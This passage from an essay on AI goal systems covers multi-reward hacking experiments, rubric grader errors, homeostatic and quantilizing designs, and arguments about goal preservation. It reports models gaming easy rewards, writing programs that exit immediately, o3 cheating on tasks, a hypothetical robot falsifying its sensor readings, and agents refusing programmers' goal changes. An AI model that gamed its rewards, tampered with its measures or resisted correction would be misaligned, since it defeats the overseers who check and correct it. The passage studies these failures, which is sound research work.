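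Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgements as data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared ensembles of five reward models that shared the same pretraining (the initial training on general text) with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In one test, a single reward model or an ensemble chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared that choice with an ordinary summary. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with a separately pretrained one.

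Some gaming remained even with separate pretraining. An assistant trained to be helpful gave about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the researchers trained a model for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes.

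All five reward models had learned from the same data, which slightly favoured longer summaries and copying. As training pushed the language model's outputs further from that data, the reward models all extrapolated in the same direction and agreed with one another, so a penalty for disagreement would not have helped. Shared errors can also mislead evaluators. A judge that had learned from the same data detected less gaming than one that had not.

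*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof that fits these results. As an ensemble grows, training on it leads to the policy that is best for the members' average reward. That average is the true reward if the members have no systematic bias, but if they share a bias, a larger ensemble leads more reliably to the wrong policy.

### Accurate measures of different things

The members of an ensemble all estimate the same quantity, but an agent's ubergoals usually concern different quantities. For example, an accurate battery gauge does not show whether the comfort reading is right. Having several ubergoals can therefore limit the damage from a false reading only through the rule that combines them.

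Combining goals can also cause a failure when every gauge is accurate, if one goal is much easier than another. Suppose the household robot gets 1 point if its battery is full at the end of the day and 1 point if the resident had a good day. It can stay near its charger or take her out:

| Plan | Chance of a full battery | Chance of a good day | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near the charger | 100% | 10% | 1.10 |
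| Take her out | 10% | 91% | 1.01 |

A robot that maximises the sum stays near the charger. If the designers value a good day at 0.9 and a full battery at 0.1, staying is worth 0.19 to them and going out 0.83.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that a simplified version of a common training method always ends up favouring the easier goal in such cases, even if the agent favours the harder one at first. The result holds for every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives some credit for achieving only one. A CogPrime agent might drop a hard ubergoal in a similar way.

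Li and colleagues then trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, using one reward for correct answers and another that was easier to get. In one test, the easier reward was for responses of fewer than 200 tokens. In the other, it was for negative final answers, which were right for only about 5% of problems. The table gives the percentage of new problems that a model solved in at least one of four attempts:

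| Rule for combining the rewards | Smaller model, brevity | Smaller model, negative answers | Larger model, brevity | Larger model, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| 90% correctness, 10% other reward | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Lower of the two | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
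| Constraint with self-adjusting weights | 14.0 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 4.0 |
| Other reward only if correct | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

When the rewards were added with equal weight and one of them was for brevity, both models stopped working problems out and just guessed, in about nine tokens. In a programming test, the easier reward was for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. The models learned to write programs that exited immediately. The larger model solved 10.8% of problems, compared with 59.3% after training on correctness alone, and the smaller model solved none.

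In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed the same failure with an equally weighted sum of rewards for accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. By the end of training, the model's average accuracy on three sets of test problems was 37.5%, down from 55.9% before training.

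The size of the effect depends on the training algorithm. Yuan and colleagues got these results with GRPO, which Li and colleagues also mainly used. With PPO, an older algorithm, the same equal sum left accuracy at 54.3%. An easy second reward is therefore a serious risk under some training methods, but it does not always ruin the main task.

### Sums let one reading pay for another

The household robot's original formula gives comfort a weight of 0.6 and learning a weight of 0.2. If the robot can falsely raise its learning reading from 0.2 to 1, its score rises by 0.16 points. It would do this even if the trick reduced the resident's comfort by 0.26, because that would lower the score by only 0.156 points.

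Checklists have the same weakness. Developers often reward a language model for the weighted share of criteria that its answer meets. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost points by meeting several easy ones.

Giving the critical measure a larger weight is an obvious remedy, but Li and colleagues found it unreliable. A weight of 90% on correctness protected the larger model from the reward for negative answers but not the smaller one. The reason lies partly in how GRPO works. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training compares each reward with the group's average, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose none of eight answers is correct and two are negative. With a weight of 0.1, the two get a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0:

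(0.1 − 0.025) / 0.043 ≈ 1.73

With a weight of 1, the result is (1 − 0.25)/0.43, also about 1.73. The weight cancels out, so on hard problems the model learns to give negative answers as strongly as it would if nothing else counted.

Yuan and colleagues instead changed the weights during training, increasing them for measures that were low, unstable or no longer improving. Average accuracy rose to 60.7%, but the average of all three measures was lower than with the equal sum (66.8 against 75.4 out of 100), so choosing by the combined score would have meant picking the less accurate model. The method also depends on the measures working properly, because a broken one that stayed low would presumably get more and more weight.

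### Minimums give one gauge a veto

If the resident's comfort is the lowest reading, a robot that maximises its lowest reading gains nothing by falsifying the others. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence for this approach from training in which a program scores each step of a model's reasoning. Replacing the sum of later scores with the lowest of them greatly reduced gaming, because adding easy steps can offset a bad step in a sum but can't raise the minimum.

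Scoring the robot by its lowest reading protects the other readings only down to that level. Suppose comfort is at 0.7, charge at 0.4 and learning at 0.2. A trick that raised the learning reading to 1 and cut comfort to 0.3 would raise the lowest reading from 0.2 to 0.3, so the robot would choose it over doing nothing. Under the original weighted sum, the robot would have rejected the trick, because it would lose 0.24 weighted points for comfort and gain only 0.16 for learning.

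A broken gauge can also determine the robot's behaviour. If the learning gauge sticks at 0.2 and the robot expects further exploration to raise it, the robot will explore indefinitely. If the robot realises that nothing will move the gauge, it has no reason to prefer one action to another as long as the other readings stay above 0.2.

Li and colleagues' reward for negative answers had a similar effect. Under the minimum rule, a model could earn a reward only on the 5% of problems whose correct answer was negative. The smaller model improved less than it would have if rewarded for correctness alone, while the larger one learned to give negative answers to most problems.

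The minimum rule also failed with the reward for brevity, but for a different reason. It gave credit only for answers that were both correct and short. The larger model's guesses met both conditions 20.5% of the time, while answers from a model trained with the last rule in the table met them 33.2% of the time. Training with the minimum rule had therefore led the larger model to guess, even though the other model's policy would have scored higher under that same rule.

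Some checklists apply a minimum by grouping criteria into one item that counts only if all of them hold. This helps only if the grader notices when a part is missing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with checklists. They looked for cases where the training grader marked a criterion as met but three stronger judges all marked it as unmet. In about a third of 53,447 such cases, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one.

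A stronger grader reduced these errors. With a weak grader, the share of newly earned credits that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training, while with a strong one it stayed between 15% and 21%.

### Limits, curves and conditions

A designer could set a limit for each measure except one, and have the agent maximise that one. For example, the robot might have to keep the resident's comfort at 0.7 or above while learning as much as possible. It can then give up any comfort above 0.7 to learn more, so her comfort will probably stay close to the limit. If the robot can inflate the comfort reading by 0.1, her real comfort can fall to 0.6 while the reading still meets the limit.

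Ordinary errors also matter most for plans near the limit. With the single noisy measure from earlier, a plan that just met a limit of 2 would have an expected V of 1. In Li and colleagues' tests, a constraint enforced by self-adjusting weights did no better than an equally weighted sum.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tried replacing sharp limits with a curve. They add up the agent's measures after transforming each of them, so that losses count for more than gains. In one version, a measure x contributes

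- ln(x + 1) if x is positive
- 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

In a plain sum, a reading of 2 cancels a reading of −2. Under this formula, −2 contributes about −6.4, and another reading would have to reach about 594 to cancel it. This makes it much harder for one measure to offset another, although a faulty gauge might still produce a reading that high. They also proposed using 1 − e^(−x) for every value. No measure can then contribute more than 1, so no single false reading, however high, can cancel a reading below about −0.69.

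The researchers tested these formulas in simple grid worlds against a method that first meets a limit on a safety measure and then maximises performance. Agents using that method sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of crossing the limit was too high. The version with the logarithm learned faster on three of four tasks. The researchers suggested that balancing several measures might also reduce the effect of Goodhart's law, because no single measure would be optimised too hard, but they left this for later work.

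Li and colleagues' remedy, the last rule in the table, gives credit for brevity, the easier reward, only when the answer is correct. A correct, brief answer earns 1, a correct but long one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. With this rule, the larger model's responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone, and its accuracy was only about 5 percentage points lower.

To decide which reward to put first, they briefly trained a copy of the model on each reward alone and picked the reward that changed the model least. They reasoned that a reward with an easy shortcut would quickly push a model into unusual behaviour. This method picked correctness in every test. But putting one reward first means the goals are no longer treated as equal, and the other measures can't correct an error in that reward. The rule also doesn't help when several goals matter equally.

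### Measures with the same omission

Several accurate measures can all leave out the same thing. The scores for comfort, charge and learning could all be high even if the resident never sees her friends, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted values still applies.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model using checklists with separate criteria for each question. Most of the gains from training came from criteria that rewarded answers for including a certain point. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges using the checklists preferred its answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Better grading could not fix this, because the checklists omitted these faults or gave them too little weight.

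Adding a measure for each omission helps if the designers know what is missing. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that every added reward gives a model something new to exploit. If the robot also earned points for the number of visitors, it would have a reason to invite people the resident dislikes.

### Tampering with every gauge

An agent that can tamper with one gauge may be able to tamper with all of them, depending on how it does so. The household robot needs a different trick to falsify the input to each of its three gauges. If each trick has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that all three work is 1 in 1,000. But if the readings are stored in the same part of its memory, a robot that can overwrite one can probably overwrite the others in the same way. The chance of falsifying all three is then close to the 10% chance of falsifying one.

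The robot can benefit from falsifying only some of its readings. If comfort is at 0.7, charge at 0.4 and learning at 0.2, a robot that maximises its lowest reading can raise its score to 0.4 by falsifying learning, to 0.7 by also falsifying charge, and to 1 by falsifying comfort as well. Because each step raises the score, a robot that learns by trial and error could find them one at a time. If comfort is the only reading it cannot falsify, it still has a reason to look after the resident, but it may let its battery run flat while doing so.

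Language models have learned to exploit two measures at once, although without tampering. Li and colleagues trained models on the sum of three rewards, for correctness, brevity and negative answers. The models exploited the last two, which were easier to earn, and got far fewer answers right. Randomly leaving out some rewards during training, as *Rubric Dropout* proposes, did not prevent this.

Designers can make tampering harder by keeping the gauges physically separate or by having an outside person, such as the visiting nurse, take one of the readings.

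## Keeping quantities in range instead of maximising them

Giving an agent more measures does not remove its reason to maximise them. Designers can weaken that reason by having the agent aim for enough of a quantity instead of as much as possible. One way is to regulate the quantity, or hold it within a range, as when the household robot keeps its satisfaction score between 0.7 and 0.9.

Satisficing means accepting any option that is good enough. If a satisficing robot needs a predicted score of at least 0.6, the rule allows it either to charge its battery (0.60) or to read the newspaper aloud (0.66). A quantilizing robot ranks the things an ordinary carer might do by predicted score, then picks one at random from the top fraction, q. With 1,000 equally likely options and q = 0.01, it picks one of the ten with the highest predicted scores. Of these methods, only regulating sets an upper limit,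 and only quantilizing takes account of how unusual an option is.

### Reward for moving towards a set point

An agent can regulate a quantity and maximise a reward at the same time, if the reward is for moving the quantity closer to a target. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed this as a theory of how animals learn. Homeostasis is the process by which living things keep conditions such as body temperature and blood sugar within narrow bounds. Each condition has a set point, and the animal's drive is its distance from all its set points together:

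D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first condition and h₁* is its set point. The numbers n and m control how steeply drive grows with distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces drive:

reward = D before − D after

Keramati and Gutkin show that with n greater than m and m greater than 1, the formula matches several facts about animals. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 5 units short of food has a drive of 25. One unit of food lowers the drive to 16, for a reward of 9. An animal only 2 units short gets a reward of 4 − 1 = 3 from the same food. If the first animal is also 5 units short of water, its reward for the food is only about 5.7, because thirst makes up much of its drive. An animal that is 1 unit short of food and eats 3 units overshoots by 2, so its reward is 1 − 4 = −3.

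They prove that a policy that maximises total discounted reward also minimises total discounted drive. Counting time in steps, with a discount factor of γ, most of the rewards cancel out and leave

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, its drive at the start, so the only way to get more reward is to keep later drive low. Without discounting (γ = 1), the total reward is just the first drive minus the last, and the drive levels in between make no difference. Suppose drive starts at 10. One plan brings it straight to 0, and another lets it rise to 30 before bringing it to 0. Without discounting, both plans earn 10. With γ = 0.9, the first still earns 10 but the second earns −20 + 0.9 × 30 = 7.

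The tabletop robot Mini receives a reward of this kind, with a set point of zero for both of its needs. Designers who want a range instead of a single set point can define drive as zero everywhere within that range.

An agent that learns from this reward acts before a quantity leaves its range. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave animals a cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the injection, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with the drive-reduction reward learned the same response. Similarly, the household robot would charge before a long outing even though its battery is still in range.

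However, a set point does not correct a bad measurement. An animal has to estimate from taste and smell how much a food will nourish it, before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that very tasty food can make this estimate too high, so the animal overeats even though its target is sensible.

### Choosing from the best ordinary options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers as a formal version of satisficing. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises her work, the ordinary options could come from a distribution of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. Taylor proved a limit on the harm that can follow:

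expected cost of quantilizing ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of an ordinary choice

This is because a quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is when people choose. At q = 0.01, the agent chooses only among actions that together make up 1% of what people do, so each becomes 100 times as likely. A harm expected once in a million ordinary choices can therefore rise to at most once in ten thousand, even if the agent has no description of that harm. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected utility.

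The earlier example of a robot with faulty estimates shows what the limit is worth. One plan in a thousand had a faulty score that put it at the top of the ranking, and a robot that took the highest score did best with 100 to 200 plans, for an expected true value, V, of about 2.3. A quantilizer with a very large number of plans gets these results:

| Fraction q | Chance of picking a faulty plan | Expected V |
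|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

At q = 1%, the quantilizer does slightly better than the maximiser's best result, and considering more plans doesn't make it do worse. But the designers have to choose q without knowing how common the faults are. At q = 0.1%, the robot picks only faulty plans, the worst outcome Taylor's limit allows.

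The limit is useful only if ordinary behaviour rarely does serious harm. If one ordinary choice in 50 does serious harm, a limit of 100 times that rate rules out nothing. The limit also weakens over a series of choices. If the robot quantilizes three successive choices separately at q = 0.01, a particular sequence of three actions can become a million times as likely (100 × 100 × 100). Quantilizing whole plans would keep the factor at 100, but the designers would then need to know how often people carry out each plan. Taylor found that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

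### Needs in target bands for a conversational agent

CogPrime already gave each demand a target range. In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) adapt this idea to an agent whose main activity is talking to people. Instead of energy or novelty, the agent regulates needs such as competence, reducing uncertainty, closeness to the user, caring for the user, and legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits). It should keep these needs within acceptable bands rather than "maximize nurturing forever".

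Each need produces an urge that grows with its gap:

urge = importance × φ(target − present level)

The function φ is a curve, such as an S-shaped one, that stays low for small gaps and climbs steeply for larger ones. With one such curve, a gap of 0.2 gives an urge of 0.05 and a gap of 0.8 gives 0.95, so a gap four times as large produces about twenty times the urge. The curve only rises with the gap, so when a need is above its target, the urge is close to zero and nothing in the formula pushes the level back down. For example, an agent that had become too attentive would stop trying to become more attentive but wouldn't try to become less so.

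In one example, a student arrives in distress for a session with an agent that teaches meditation. The agent's estimates of unmet need rise for caring, closeness and competence. It considers several actions, including empathising, guiding the student's breathing and staying silent. A fast method, which responds to the most urgent need, favours empathising. A slower one, which scores each action against all the goals, favours empathising first and then guiding the student's breathing. The agent blends the two preferences, giving the fast method more weight when urgency is high. Here it chooses to empathise and then guide the student's breathing. If the student then seems better, the agent becomes more likely to do the same in similar cases.

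For each goal, the slower method multiplies the considerations together, so a very low one lowers the whole product, and an objection can reduce that goal's contribution to zero. Mikeda and Goertzel compare this to a veto. But the method then adds up the contributions of the different goals, so a high score on one can outweigh an objection on another. Suppose caring and legitimacy each have a weight of 0.5. A reply that scores 0.9 for caring and 0 for legitimacy, because of a total objection, gets 0.45. It beats a cautious reply that scores 0.4 for both and gets 0.40. An objection works as a real veto only if the designers count it against every goal.

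Two "overgoals" sit above the needs. They come from MetaMo, a formal framework that Lian and Goertzel presented in 2025. Individuation pulls the agent towards keeping its identity and respecting its limits, and transcendence pulls it towards exploring and changing. Together they control how quickly the agent's motivational state can change:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × proposed state

α = α₀ × (1 − individuation) + β₀ × transcendence

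Suppose the designers set α₀ to 0.3 and β₀ to 0.2. With individuation at 0.9 and transcendence at 0.1, α is 0.05, so the agent moves a twentieth of the way to the proposed state. With individuation at 0.2 and transcendence at 0.8, α is 0.4. Mikeda and Goertzel intend the tension between the overgoals to be permanent, because individuation alone would make an agent rigid and transcendence alone would make it reckless.

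MetaMo also includes a condition meant to keep behaviour stable. Let F be one full update, in which the agent interprets its situation and then decides what to do, and let d be the distance between two motivational states. The condition is

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, with c less than 1

If two copies of the agent are in the same conversation and one is a little more anxious, the condition requires the difference between them after each update to be at most c times the previous difference, plus a small allowance, ε. If c is 0.8, ε is 0.01 and the copies start 0.5 apart, they are at most 0.41 apart after one update and about 0.10 after ten. With further updates, this limit falls towards 0.05. A small disturbance therefore cannot grow into a large change of behaviour over a few turns.

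An agent can be stable in this sense and still behave badly. For example, one that ended up in the same harmful state from every starting point would satisfy the condition with c equal to 0.

Nobody has tested the design as a whole. Mikeda and Goertzel present it as a synthesis, not a complete working system, and their two example agents are illustrations without experimental results. They have not yet shown that the rule for scoring actions satisfies the stability condition. They also warn that a system could learn to imitate compliance while pursuing something else, so they propose recording the agent's states and actions for people to inspect. These records would show that the caring need had returned to its band, but not whether the student was any better.

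### Language models asked to keep quantities in range

In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that an agent has less reason to take extreme actions when its goal has an upper limit. He built simple grid worlds to test whether agents can handle such goals. In one, an agent must keep both food and drink in range while collecting gold and silver, and extra food does not make up for a lack of drink.

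In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave similar tasks to two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step, the model read the current levels, its separate rewards and the full history, and replied with one or two numbers. Each model did every task 10 times, with 100 steps per run.

In the simplest task, each model chose how much to consume to keep one level near a target, while random changes pushed the level up or down. It earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but once the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded.

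A second version had two independent levels, each with a target of 100. Now both models sometimes drove one level far above its target. These are some of the failures that Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe, including two from a task with growing totals:

| Model and task | Early behaviour | Result after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two levels | Close to both targets for about 40 steps | Second level 227 above target |
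| GPT-4o mini, two levels | Close to both targets for about 9 steps | Second level 10,978 above target |
| GPT-4o mini, two levels | Close to both targets at first | Second level 131 above target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, two totals | Fairly balanced for about 7 steps | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| GPT-4o mini, two totals, with a hint to balance them | Balanced for one step | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

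In the most extreme run, the model increased its consumption by 5 units at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units in one step. In that step, it earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for being so far above the target. The right response was to consume nothing and wait for the level to fall. The models could do this when they had only one level to manage.

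The task with two totals had no upper limit. At each step, the model divided up to 10 units between them. Each extra unit was worth less as its total grew, and there was a penalty for imbalance. Near the end of its run, Claude 3.5 Haiku kept adding to the larger total, even though adding 10 units there earned 0.9 points and adding them to the smaller total would have earned 6.3. A hint about balance improved results noticeably but did not prevent every failure.

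In a fourth task, the models harvested a resource that grows back. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20, but then in one run repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4, when it could have taken 5 at every step without reducing the stock. Here it took too little, so a general tendency to maximise cannot explain all of its mistakes.

The runaway behaviour lost points on every task, so the models were not gaming their rewards either. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations without claiming to know which is right. The models may have continued the pattern of their own recent replies, which would fit the steady increases of 5. They may have fallen back on a habit of maximising, or their training may have added rewards together in a way that favours concentrating on one. The models had not run out of context, since the history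 they received was far from filling it.

In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a separate account of the experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that once a model began to run away, it usually did not recover. They found logs of single runs more informative than averages, which hide the failures because these began at different steps and affected different levels. The published examples therefore show that such failures happen, but not how often. Both models were small and date from 2024, so the results may not hold for models of late 2026.

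The experiments test language models as controllers. A few lines of ordinary code would have handled the two-level task by consuming only enough to make up each shortfall. Designs such as Mikeda and Goertzel's compute needs and urges outside the language model, which should avoid this failure.

Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, tested a controller of this type. It tracks the intensity, emotional tone and repetition of a conversation as three numbers, and sends the language model instructions for adjusting its manner. The aim is to stop the model from escalating when a user provokes it, giving in to flattery or repeating itself when stuck. Models with the controller were calmer in 15 of 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. The three comparisons without a significant difference all involved one model that had little room to improve. Sharma, whose company develops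 the controller, had not yet tested it against deliberate attacks. The results are encouraging for regulating a model's tone, but they don't show whether the same method could regulate something harder to measure, such as how well a user is doing.

### Extreme ways to stay in range

A target range limits the quantity but not the effort an agent may put into keeping it there. Suppose the household robot gets 1 point for every day on which its score stays between 0.7 and 0.9, and expects to work for 10,000 days. With a 1% chance of failure each day, it expects to lose 100 points. Cutting the chance to 0.1% gains 90 points, cutting it to 0.01% gains another 9, and the next tenfold cut gains 0.9. The gains shrink but never reach zero. If the robot loses no points by adding spare batteries, extra sensors and door locks, it has a reason to keep adding them, even if the locks keep out the resident's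 friends.

This objection applies to an agent that predicts whether it will stay in range and maximises the probability that it does. It does not apply to a thermostat, which responds only to the present temperature, but a thermostat also cannot prepare for a cold night. Keramati and Gutkin's learning agent lies between the two. It prepares for trouble it can foresee, but it discounts future outcomes, so it places less value on preventing trouble in the distant future.

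The designers could subtract a penalty for the resources the robot uses, so that it would stop adding locks once the penalty for another lock exceeded the benefit. The penalty would have to cover every downside that matters. They could also let the robot accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of staying in range, but it would then have no reason either to prefer the extreme plan or to reject it. According to MIRI, satisficing in general has a similar problem, because building a maximiser can be a very effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer would rarely build a maximiser, provided that people rarely build one.

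Tampering is the other way to stay in range. In the earlier example, the household robot could reach a score of 0.66 by reading the newspaper, or 0.72 by fastening the wristband to a toy and hanging a photograph in front of the camera. A robot with a target range of 0.7 to 0.9 would choose the toy and the photograph, because only that plan reaches the range. If it could also write to its own memory, it could set the score to 0.8 and leave it there.

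Regulation gives a robot less reason to tamper when honest work is enough. If reading the newspaper had brought the score to 0.75, the regulating robot would have gained nothing from the photograph, while a maximiser would still have preferred any trick that scored higher. The risk that a regulating robot tampers is therefore greatest when a need is hard to meet. A quantilizer is protected in a different way, because it chooses among the actions carers ordinarily take, and carers seldom fasten wristbands to toys. If carers tampered in one choice in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would tamper in at most one choice in ten thousand, however high the false score.

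### Satisfaction measured against expectation

Some satisfaction scores have a target that moves with the agent's expectations. In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), the AI researcher Itamar Arel describes an agent whose wellbeing depends on doing better than it expected. Once the agent receives a bonus regularly, the bonus "becomes the new norm" and no longer brings the same satisfaction. Arel concludes that the agent will strive for more without limit, and that a capable system of this kind will inevitably endanger humanity.

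In a simple version, satisfaction is the reward minus the expected reward, and after each step the expectation moves halfway towards the reward just received. Suppose the robot expects 0.5 and starts to receive 0.7 at every step. Its satisfaction is 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05, and soon almost nothing. To keep its satisfaction at 0.1, it needs a reward of 0.6 at the first step and 0.05 more at each step after that.

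If rewards cannot exceed 1, the robot reaches the ceiling after eight increases. Its total satisfaction over any period is twice the rise in its expectation, so if it starts from 0.5, it can never collect more than 1 point in total. Endless striving therefore requires a reward with no ceiling, such as money or territory. Even then, showing that danger is inevitable requires further assumptions about how powerful the agent is and whether its rewards come at people's expense.

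William Rapaport, replying in the same book, accepts Arel's mathematics for the sake of argument but does not accept that the danger is inevitable. Humans presumably try to maximise their wellbeing too, and sometimes endanger one another, but they have developed ways to reduce the danger. Arel suggests educating such a system or limiting its mental capacity. Rapaport answers that anything with general intelligence would have to understand language and reason consciously, so people could negotiate with it without limiting its capacity.

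Being able to discuss a conflict does not give either side a reason to compromise. If each concession becomes the new norm, an agent of Arel's type will soon seek another. Language models can already discuss their conduct, but OpenAI's o3 cheated on tasks even though it could recognise cheating when asked.

As with CogPrime's Pleasure, an agent of this type can raise its score more easily by lowering its expectations. Suppose the robot can reset its expectation to 0 before each step while its reward stays at 0.7. Its satisfaction is then 0.7 at every step. After two steps it has 1.4 points, more than it could ever collect by improving its rewards up to the ceiling.

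## Which goal systems survive learning and self-modification

The household robot in the earlier examples keeps the goals its designers gave it. A more capable agent might rewrite its own code, and learning can change what a goal means to an agent even if the code stays the same. The main argument for a single top-level goal is that the agent would have a reason to protect it through these changes.

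### The argument for preserving a goal

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, describes a design whose only top-level goal is Friendliness, roughly meaning that the agent benefits people and doesn't harm them. The argument that such a goal would last has five steps:

1. The agent wants other things only as far as it expects them to serve its top-level goal.
2. It treats a change to its own code like any other action, and predicts the results.
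3. It judges those results by the goal it has now.
4. A later version with a different goal would probably do less for the present one.
5. The agent therefore avoids changing its goal, and tries to prevent or repair accidental changes.

In the first step, the agent passes value back from outcomes to the events it predicts will lead to them. If an outcome is worth 14.81 and an event has an 83% chance of leading to it, the event is worth 0.83 × 14.81 ≈ 12.29. If the agent learns that the event doesn't lead to the outcome, the event is worth nothing.

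Yudkowsky compares a well-built goal system to a fast sorting procedure. If somebody replaced a self-improving agent's fast procedure with a slow one and deleted all memory of the original, the agent would eventually write a fast one again, because speed is useful to it. He expects that an agent that wants to be Friendly would similarly restore the parts of its design that keep it Friendly. This works only if enough of the original goal remains for the agent to notice that something is missing.

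Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, extends the argument to almost any goal. A change to an agent's code affects everything it does afterwards, so the agent has a reason to study itself first and work out exactly what its goals are. Otherwise, an agent that loved books might end up burning them after an arsonist influenced it. Omohundro expects agents to turn their goals into an explicit utility function and guard it. He bases this on the claim, which Thornley disputes, that an agent must maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation.

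He allows three exceptions. First, a utility function could refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its stored utility function has the value zero. Second, an agent might delete parts of a very large utility function to save memory if it never expected to use them. Third, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would set back its other goals, and let others see this desire to deter them from doing harm. The third exception could matter most where many agents compete, because they might all move towards whatever goals are most useful in bargaining.

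Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, also predicts that almost all self-improving systems will protect the way they measure utility from corruption, to avoid counterfeit utility, which is a high reading without the result it is supposed to represent. In his talk, the prediction depends on how designers word the goal. The chess machine mentioned earlier gains nothing from a false count of its wins unless its goal is the count itself. A robot that maximises its satisfaction score has that kind of goal, so it has a reason to stop the number from falling, but not to keep it accurate.

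The argument applies to agents with several goals as well as to agents with one. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an agent that has three top-level goals and whose programmers want to delete the third. The agent predicts that its future self will fulfil all three of its present goals if it refuses, but only two if it agrees, so it refuses.

An agent with several goals needs a way to judge a change by all of them. In CogPrime, an ubergoal (a top-level goal) has zero urgency while its demand is in range. Suppose the agent has plenty of novelty and considers deleting its novelty code to save processing time. If it judged the change by its urgent goals alone, it would have no reason to keep the code. Designers could prevent this by having the agent judge changes to its own code by every ubergoal, urgent or not, or by forbidding such changes, as CogPrime does for immature systems.

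### Keeping a goal open to correction

An agent that protects its goals may resist correction. One remedy, described earlier, is for the agent to treat what people tell it as evidence about its goal. Yudkowsky proposed an early version called external reference semantics, in which the agent treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about what Friendliness really is.

He shows how strong such evidence can be with a simpler question. An agent puts the chance that curiosity leads to discoveries at 10%. It expects its programmers to tell it so 90% of the time if this is true, and 0.01% of the time if it is false. In 100,000 possible worlds, they make the statement in 9,000 where it is true and 9 where it is false. When the agent hears it, the chance rises to

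9,000 / (9,000 + 9) ≈ 99.9%

An agent that thinks about Friendliness this way has no reason to resist correction, because it expects to be wrong in some respects and expects its programmers to know more than it does.

The method can fail if the designers only attach probabilities to the goals and give the agent a signal that adjusts them. Yudkowsky warns that the agent may then pursue the signal itself. He imagines an AI that concludes its real goal is its programmer's satisfaction with its goal system, and decides to rewire the programmer's brain to maximise that satisfaction.

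### Small errors over many revisions

Goertzel objected in 2002 that an agent could lose Friendliness while trying to preserve it. If one revision made the agent slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it would use this weaker judgement to check the next revision, which could make its judgement worse still. He thought such an error was almost inevitable at some point.

If each revision has a 99% chance of leaving the goal intact, the chance that it is still intact after 100 revisions is

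0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

This assumes that every revision carries the same 1% risk, whatever happened in earlier ones, and that nobody repairs an error. But errors could have a common cause. If one agent in 100 has a flaw that corrupts its goal in the first revision, and the others never make a mistake, 99% of the agents still have their original goal after 100 revisions. Goertzel worried about one error making another more likely. That would not change the 37%, which covers only agents that have not yet made an error, but the other 63% would end up further from the original goal.

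Correction from outside makes a large difference. Suppose people notice and repair a corrupted goal with a probability of 20% at each revision. The share of agents with an intact goal then settles at

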